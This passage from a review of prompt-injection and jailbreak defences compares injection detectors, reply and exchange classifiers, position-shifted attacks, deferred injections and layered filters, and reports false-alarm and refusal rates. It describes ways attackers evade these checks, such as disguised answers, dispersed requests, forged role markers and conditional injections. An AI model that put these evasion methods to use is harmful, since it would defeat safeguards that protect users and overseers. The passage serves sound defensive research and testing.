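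Kawasaki and Lee's replacement, AttnDA, gives every head a positive or negative weight. It reached 0.94 when trained on AgentDojo, but no more than 0.65 when trained on other data. These figures are rough because they had only 51 AgentDojo samples for training and testing combined. Their 95% interval for the 0.94 is 0.84 to 1.00.

### Detecting an injection or its effect

A model can process an injected instruction without following it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026), Gupta and Tembey asked whether internal signals respond to the presence of an injection or to its success. They compared five signals on two open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts per model. Every prompt had the same layout, with a trusted task followed by outside content.

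The researchers replaced some failed attacks in the collection with modified versions that worked, 53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma. They did not use the detectors' scores to design these versions. A language model judged each reply twice, and a further review settled disagreements and uncertain cases. An attack counted as successful only if the reply did a meaningful part of what the injection asked. In total, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

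The five signals were:

- PIShield, a linear probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones, which reads the last token of the prompt.
- J-Lens, which translates internal states into words the model may be about to use and looks for concepts such as "injection" and "fraud". It reads parts of the injected text and the first 20 tokens of the reply.
- Attention Tracker, as described above.
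- A role probe, adapted from Ye and colleagues' work, which samples up to 16 tokens of the outside content and measures how much the model represents them as a system message.
- An exposure probe, which reads the last token before the reply. Gupta and Tembey trained it on AgentDojo to recognise when an agent has just read an injection.

The table gives the AUROC for successful and failed attacks separately, each against the same harmless prompts:

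| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| J-Lens | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

PIShield and J-Lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that these two signals pick up the model's recognition of an injection, which may also help the model resist it. The other three signals were better at detecting successful attacks, which fits the idea that they reflect the injection's influence on the reply.

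An overall score hides this difference. On Gemma, PIShield had the best overall AUROC, 0.94, while Attention Tracker scored only 0.71. But failed attacks made up 72% of the collection, and Attention Tracker did better than PIShield on the attacks that worked. A company that chose a detector by its overall score could end up with one that mostly catches attacks the model would have resisted.

It is less clear whether the exposure probe detects an attack's presence or its effect. Like PIShield's probe, it was trained on labels that recorded only whether an injection was present, and it reads a token at the end of the input. Yet one probe did better on successful attacks and the other on failed ones. The two had different training data, and successful attacks may differ from failed ones in wording, length or type. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge these possibilities and call for tests with matched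 attacks.

*BASIS*, a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues that Gupta and Tembey summarise, provides stronger evidence for the distinction. It trained separate probes to detect whether an injection was present and whether it succeeded. The presence probe detected injections perfectly, but its AUROC for predicting which of them would succeed was only 0.71, compared with 0.95 for a probe trained on success.

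Attention Tracker's high scores here seem to conflict with its near-chance result on AgentDojo. This may be partly because Kawasaki and Lee did not score successful attacks separately. The prompts also differed, as Gupta and Tembey's layout clearly separates the task from the outside content and AgentDojo's tool outputs are long. Because Gupta and Tembey tested only one layout, their study can't show that any of the five signals works equally well in every placement.

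### Checking the answer

A response classifier is a guard model that classifies the reply, sometimes together with the prompt, in the same way that a prompt guard classifies prompts. If users see the reply as the model writes it, the classifier has to repeat the check every few tokens and stop the reply once the score crosses a threshold.

When a classifier reads only the reply, the adversarial string's position in the prompt can't directly affect the classifier's output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which combined a prompt classifier with a reply classifier. The reply classifier helped stop GCG and other attacks. According to Anthropic, the system reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

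Checking only the reply fails when the harm is not visible there. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. The drawback for the attacker is that such disguises can make the model less capable. In two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% in one and 49% in the other.

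Some undisguised answers are harmful only in a particular culture. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on replies about things people should not do in seven Southeast Asian countries. Llama Guard 3 scored 92 out of 100 on general replies and 67 on the cultural ones, both in English. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between catching harmful replies and raising false alarms. The gap may partly reflect the labels, because the researchers counted replies as harmful when annotators reached no clear majority.

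### Reading prompt and answer together

Anthropic's newer design uses an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt alone, then checks the reply in small batches as the model writes it, with the whole conversation as context. Checking the reply helps when an attacker has scattered a request through harmless text. A prompt filter may miss the pieces, but the model often has to put them together to answer, which makes the request easier to detect.

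Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues put a linear probe in front of it. The probe reads all layers of the protected model and scores the exchange as it develops. If the score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone.

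Training the probe posed a problem because each label covers a whole exchange, which may become harmful only near the end. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless text and have different labels, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on the shared part. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token's error a different weight:

weight(*t*) = e^*z*(*t*) / (sum of e^*z* over all scored tokens)

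Here *z*(*t*) is the average probe score over the latest 16 tokens. If an exchange had only two such averages, −3 and 3, their weights would be 0.2% and 99.8%. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm is penalized heavily. Averaging also prevents one odd token from stopping a reply. In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average, which needs less memory.

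Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked across eight dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
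|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger exchange classifier | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last row shows the production system. Cunningham and colleagues measured its refusal rate on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

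In roughly 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. But the vulnerability counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable and every attempt were independent, there would still be a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the last system. The protected models, questions and payments also varied between tests. The evidence for lower cost is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the production system is safer than the other three. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools.

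Anthropic has since used broader classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model. When it launched in 2026, SecurityWeek reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had found no universal jailbreak, and that at least 95% of sessions never triggered a switch to a less capable model. Anthropic (2026) later added safeguards after events that led to an export control directive. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut switches caused by biology questions by about 85%. Both percentages are based on switches, many of which came from a filter that initially blocked almost all biology questions, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.05% refusal rate.

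### Actions, context and access

An agent may send money or delete a file before it writes a final answer, so the system must check each action before the agent carries it out. Gupta and Tembey point out that a signal taken from the prompt can block an action in advance, whereas a signal that needs part of the reply can only delay or monitor it. Kawasaki and Lee describe another method, MELON, which repeats each step with the user's request hidden. If the agent still chooses the same action, the outside content probably caused it. MELON tests for an injection's effect without locating the injected text, but it doubles the computation for each step.

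Even the full exchange may not contain the context needed to tell whether an answer is harmful. Anthropic notes that legitimate security testers and criminals may ask for the same help, and that the difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission. It therefore has Fable 5's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. Lek and colleagues found that the prompt can also mislead a classifier about a harmless reply.

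Probes and attention-based detectors both need access to the model's internals, but attention-based detectors can use much more memory because they need attention weights, which efficient software usually doesn't store. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, storing these weights for a 2,048-token prompt raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. Attackers who know about an internal detector can also adapt their attacks to avoid triggering it.

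## What must a position-robust defence cover, and how should it be tested?

None of the five families of defence covers every place where adversarial text can appear, so a company has to combine several and test the combination in each place. In the table below, "covered" means a defence should work about as well in that place as anywhere else against the kind of attack it targets. "Conditional" means the result depends on a setting, the length of the text or the particular model. "Uncovered" means the family adds nothing there. (T) marks a rating backed by at least one test or proof, and (I) marks one inferred from how the defence works.

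| Where the adversarial text is | Perplexity | Erasing or scrambling | Intent classifiers and injection detectors | Internal state | Reply checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Covered (I) | Conditional (T) | Conditional (T) | Conditional (T) | Covered (I) |
| Inside the request | Covered (I) | Conditional (T) | Conditional (T) | Conditional (T) | Covered (I) |
| After the request | Covered (T) | Covered (T) | Conditional (T) | Conditional (T) | Covered (T) |
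| Spread through the request | Conditional (T) | Conditional (T) | Conditional (T) | Conditional (I) | Conditional (T) |
| In quoted content or tool output | Conditional (T) | Conditional (I) | Conditional (T) | Conditional (T) | Conditional (I) |
| Across turns | Conditional (I) | Uncovered (I) | Conditional (T) | Conditional (T) | Conditional (I) |
| In role markers | Uncovered (I) | Uncovered (I) | Conditional (I) | Conditional (I) | Covered (I) |
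| Beside images | Uncovered (I) | Uncovered (I) | Conditional (I) | Conditional (I) | Covered (I) |

The perplexity ratings assume an unreadable string and a filter that scores every window of the input. Every rating in that column would be "uncovered" for fluent text. The ratings for reply checks assume that the harm is visible in the reply. Erase-and-check can protect the front and middle of a prompt only in insertion mode, which takes more computation.

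The last two rows are entirely inferred, because Shayegani and colleagues tested how changed roles and image positions affect models, not filters. These changes leave the words of the request intact, so an intent classifier that recognises the request should still flag it. They add no unusual text for a perplexity filter to detect and no string for erase-and-check to delete.

An attack can also be spread over time. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied injected instructions that take effect only in a later turn, once some condition holds. They built 896 pairs of injections with the same goal, document and set of tools, where one injection asked for immediate action and the other for deferred action. On average across seven models, the immediate versions led to a harmful tool call 2.4% of the time and the deferred versions 16.5%.

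In the same study, a model trained with the method from *SecAlign* (2024), which teaches a model to ignore instructions in outside data, blocked all the immediate injections but carried out 11.8% of the deferred ones, every time in the later turn. A test that ended after the agent had read the document would have recorded a perfect score. To stop such attacks, a system has to recognise the conditional instruction when the document arrives or check the agent's actions for the rest of the conversation.

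### Does training at one placement help at the others?

Training a model to resist attacks in one position sometimes helps in others, but how much varies widely. In 2024, Howe and colleagues trained spam classifiers of many sizes on emails with GCG suffixes, then attacked them with strings in other positions. The larger classifiers kept most of their new resistance when the string was 90% of the way through the email. Smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No classifier reliably resisted prefixes, although the researchers ran that test with only one random seed because it needed so much computation. In 2026, He and colleagues trained a film-review classifier against attacks at the end of the input and found a similar pattern, with almost no gain against attacks at the front.

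Resistance to prompt injection transferred better in *SecAlign*. The researchers trained Llama 3 with injections only at the end of the data and tested it on about 9,100 examples, each with its own injected task:

| Position of the injection | Attack success with no defence | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 54.7% | 11.0% |
| Middle | 39.5% | 3.6% |
| End | 64.0% | 6.5% |

Attack success fell by 80% at the start and by about 90% in the other two positions. Transfer may have been better partly because these attacks were readable instructions, which the model could learn to recognise by their meaning. The attacks were also fixed, so an attacker who designed an injection for the start of the data might do better than 11%.

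The same training also taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last. *SecAlign* could not detect this side effect because each of its usefulness tests contained only one legitimate instruction. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found it after applying the method to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and testing it on AgentDojo's agent tasks. When the system prompt also contained instructions, the user's request came last, and the model returned an empty reply.

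The researchers then moved about half of the training injections to the start of the data:

| Llama 3.3 | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Trained on injections at the end | 15.5% | 0% |
| Trained on injections at the start or end | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The 0% in the second row is a poor measure of security because an attacker can't hijack a model that does nothing. Varying the position removed the shortcut and raised attack success only slightly.

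The trained models' usefulness depended on the source of their example answers as well as on position. Both trained models in the table learned from answers that the original Llama model had written, and the one trained with varied positions completed 84.5% of tasks. When the researchers kept the varied positions but used answers from an older OpenAI model, the trained model completed only 15.5%. With answers from GPT-5, it completed 57.7%.

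*Meta-SecAlign* placed adversarial text only at the start and end of the data during training, so a tester would still need to check the middle. Similarly, the models that Shayegani and colleagues trained across chat layouts still need a test on an unfamiliar layout. If resistance collapses in either test, the model has probably learned the training positions or layouts rather than a general rule.

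### Moving the attack and rebuilding it

Moving an attack can weaken the attack as well as the defence, so a test of placement needs to measure both. The tester takes one adversarial string and places it before, inside and after the request, then spreads its tokens through the request. The wording stays the same, so any change in the filter's detection rate comes from position. The tester should also run every version with no defence, because a low success rate at the front may mean only that a string made for the end doesn't work there.

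In the second stage, the tester searches for a new attack at each placement with the defence switched on. This measures the risk from an attacker who knows about the defence and can choose the placement. This stage matters most for a defence with a known weak spot, such as one that protects a fixed window of tokens. He et al. acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed around their own defended window.

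Equal effort is hard to define across placements because the same number of search steps can require very different amounts of computation. Suppose a tester tries many ten-token strings with a 200-token request. If the string comes last, software can process the request once, store the result and process only the ten tokens of each new string. If the string comes first, every token of the request depends on it, so each attempt involves all 210 tokens, or 21 times as many. A tester should therefore report both the number of steps and the computation used for each placement.

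An average success rate across placements can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an attack succeeds on 4 of 100 requests as a prefix, 12 as an infix, 2 as a suffix and 30 when dispersed. The average is 12%, but an attacker who always uses the most effective placement, dispersal, succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker who tries all four placements on each request succeeds on between 30% and 48% of requests, depending on how many are vulnerable to more than one placement.

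That last range includes the benefit of four tries, so the fair comparison is with four separate attacks that all use the dispersed placement. The two-try figures of Eddoubi and colleagues lack this kind of control. If at least one of those four attacks succeeds on 45% of requests, the extra tries could explain most of the gain from using several placements.

### Does it matter if every defence can be broken?

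Fixed collections of attacks overstate robustness because real attackers can adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. They deliberately assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and did not study how hard each defence was to break. A defence that fails their test can still be useful in practice if it makes attacks slow or expensive.

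Cunningham and colleagues reported how long paid testers took to jailbreak models guarded by Anthropic's classifiers. The testers found four jailbreaks that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions despite the older pair of prompt and reply classifiers, and estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each. They found one such jailbreak against the newer exchange classifier, after 100 hours. One case is weak evidence of how long a jailbreak typically takes, but it suggests that the newer design made the testers' work harder.

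The value of that extra work depends on how often the attacker can reuse the result. If an attack takes 100 hours to build and works in 10,000 inboxes, the attacker has spent 36 seconds per inbox, compared with 100 hours if it works in only one. Shi and colleagues therefore concentrate on attacks that work in many contexts, since an attacker can build one with little effort and use it against many people. Tests should report the time, computation and number of attempts before the first success, and whether the same attack then works on new requests and at other placements.

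More adversarial training doesn't necessarily keep a defender ahead. Howe and colleagues found that, for classifiers of a given size, doubling the compute used for adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate. The defender gained even less from extra training when the attacker used a placement that was not in the training data. Larger classifiers shifted the balance towards the defender. If that trend continues beyond the 12 billion parameters of the largest classifier tested, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending.

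### Harmless look-alikes and unfamiliar attacks

A filter that raises few false alarms on ordinary prompts can still raise many on harmless text that resembles an attack. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes an independent developer's open-source filter and the effect of adding a detector that compares prompts with known attacks. The detector caused no new false alarms on the 56 harmless prompts in one public collection, but on 339 harmless prompts chosen for their attack-like vocabulary, it raised the number of false alarms from 3 to 13 (0.9% to 3.8%).

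The 56 prompts were also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in *n* independent harmless prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level, or about 5% for 56 prompts. A tester needs about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

Those prompts should include a clean copy of the text for every placement, as well as harmless text that resembles an attack, because Kale and Vishwanath's matched examples revealed false alarms that ordinary tests had missed. If a tester moves an injection from the end of an email to the middle, the set should also include the same email without the injection and the same email with a harmless instruction in the middle. Testers should also report results separately for different groups of users. The first *Constitutional Classifiers* system, for example,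 blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry questions, about nine times the increase across all traffic.

Tests should include some types of attack that are absent from the training data. Munirathinam built a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style. It scored an F1 of 1 on a set of artificial examples released with the paper, but 0 on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections. Testing only on more examples from the first set would have missed this failure.

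Szczepaniak and colleagues' proposed remedy for deferred injections needs the same test. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, existing detectors caught at most 52.7% of deferred injections. The researchers trained a new detector, DeFuse, on artificial examples of these attacks, and it reduced the share that succeeded from 34.3% to 3.0%. But the same generator produced the training attacks and the paired test collection, so the 3.0% may not hold for deferred instructions with other wording. The harmless half of the training data was ordinary emails, so it would have included harmless conditional requests, such as "If you're free on Friday, call me", only where an email happened to contain one.

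### Comparing a defence with no defence

Every test should include the unprotected model because a defence can make matters worse. *SecAlign* compared several ways of warning a model about injections in its prompt. The table gives the success rate of the strongest readable attack:

| Defence | First-generation Llama | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 51% |
| Warning not to follow instructions in the data | 79% | 35% |
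| Repeating the user's task after the data | 38% | 55% |

The warning helped only Llama 3, and repeating the task helped only the older model. The two increases of four points may be due to chance. Even so, a company that chose a defence based on results from one model could get no protection on the other. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, SmoothLLM also appeared to make one model less safe.

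The comparison must also measure how well the model performs ordinary tasks. In *SecAlign*'s tests, an older training method, StruQ, kept attack success at or below 2.1% at all three positions, but it also reduced the model's usefulness score from 50 to 19 because the model often failed to answer the user. Shi and colleagues similarly warn that undefended models may resist an injection only because they are poor at following any instructions.

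### The cost of checking everywhere

More coverage usually means more checks, and each check can cause a false alarm. If a filter examines *n* independent windows and each has a false-positive rate of *f*, the chance of flagging a harmless prompt is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a filter checks 20 windows, each with a 0.1% false-positive rate, and the errors are independent, it flags about 2% of harmless prompts. Keeping the rate for the whole prompt at 0.1% would require a rate of about 0.005% per window. Overlapping windows share text, so their errors are not independent and the true increase is usually smaller.

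How much a false alarm matters depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a company receives a million inputs, of which 1% are attacks, and its filter catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs. The filter catches 9,500 of the 10,000 attacks and raises 9,900 false alarms, so slightly under half of its alarms are real. If only 0.1% of inputs are attacks, it catches 950 of them and raises 9,990 false alarms, and about 9% of its alarms are real. In general,

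share of alarms that are real = *rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

where *r* is the share of attacks caught, *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks and *f* is the false-positive rate for a whole input.

An excellent AUROC doesn't remove this problem. DeFuse had an AUROC of 0.9994, but its 3.0% attack success rate came from a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless documents. In a stream where 0.1% of documents are attacks, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every attack. Akinrele and Gowda therefore argue for comparing detectors at fixed, low false-positive rates. They also say that detectors' confidence scores are often too high, so a company has to check the threshold against real outcomes.

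The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only sends the input to a second model, a company can tolerate many false alarms. If an alarm blocks a customer or stops an agent mid-task, even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high.

### Combining layers

Adding a second filter can either increase or reduce false alarms, depending on how the system combines the two verdicts. The table assumes a million inputs, 1,000 of which are attacks:

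| System | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two such filters, blocking if either raises an alarm | 998 | 19,880 | 5% |
| A sensitive first filter, then a second check on whatever it flags | 950 | 999 | 49% |

In the last row, the first filter catches 99% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless inputs. The second catches 96% of the attacks that reach it and flags 2% of the harmless inputs that do. Together they catch as many attacks as the single filter, with a tenth of the false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues used this approach in their two-classifier cascade. They set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing, and about 10% of traffic then went to the larger classifier.

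The middle row assumes that the two filters make independent mistakes. Two intent classifiers with similar training data tend to miss the same disguised requests, so the second may catch few extra attacks. Filters that use different signals, like the probe and classifier in Anthropic's production system, are a better combination.

The coverage table can help a designer choose layers with different weaknesses. A windowed perplexity filter can catch an unreadable string anywhere in a document, and an intent classifier that reads the document in sections can catch a plainly harmful request. An exchange classifier may catch a request whose pieces are combined only in the reply. None of these reliably detects a forged role marker, so the server has to prevent forgery when it encodes the text. *Meta-SecAlign* also relies on that protection, since it assumes outside data can't escape the part of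 the template reserved for it.

Testing layers separately doesn't show how well they work together. Munirathinam designed 20 attacks to evade the writing-style detector, which caught none of them. The full set of detectors caught all 20, or 14 without its machine-learning classifier. This supports using several layers, but the attacks targeted only one of them. Testers also need to attack the whole system at once, using attacks that can vary the wording, placement and timing together.

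### Limiting what a compromised agent can do

An agent's permissions can limit the damage from an attack that every filter misses. Suppose an agent pays bills, and software outside the model allows payments only to accounts the user has already approved. An injected request to pay a new account will fail whether it was at the start of the bill, in the middle or in a message from an hour earlier, because the software checks the payment and doesn't need to find the injection.

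Munirathinam reviews several systems from 2026 that work this way. ClawGuard blocks tool calls that break rules the user has confirmed for the session. Prismata gives each tool a trust level and restricts what a web agent can do with content from less trusted tools. Such systems can work alongside detectors, because permissions limit the harm when a detector misjudges whether an input is malicious.

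Permissions can't prevent harm that an agent does through actions its job requires. The recruiter's system in David C's example has to be able to recommend candidates, so a rule about allowed actions would not stop a hidden line in a CV from changing its recommendation. The recruiter could require a person to read the CV before inviting anyone to an interview, but the system would then save less time. Permissions also do little against a jailbreak when the harm is in the answer itself, so the defender still depends on the model's refusal and on filters that check the prompt and the reply.
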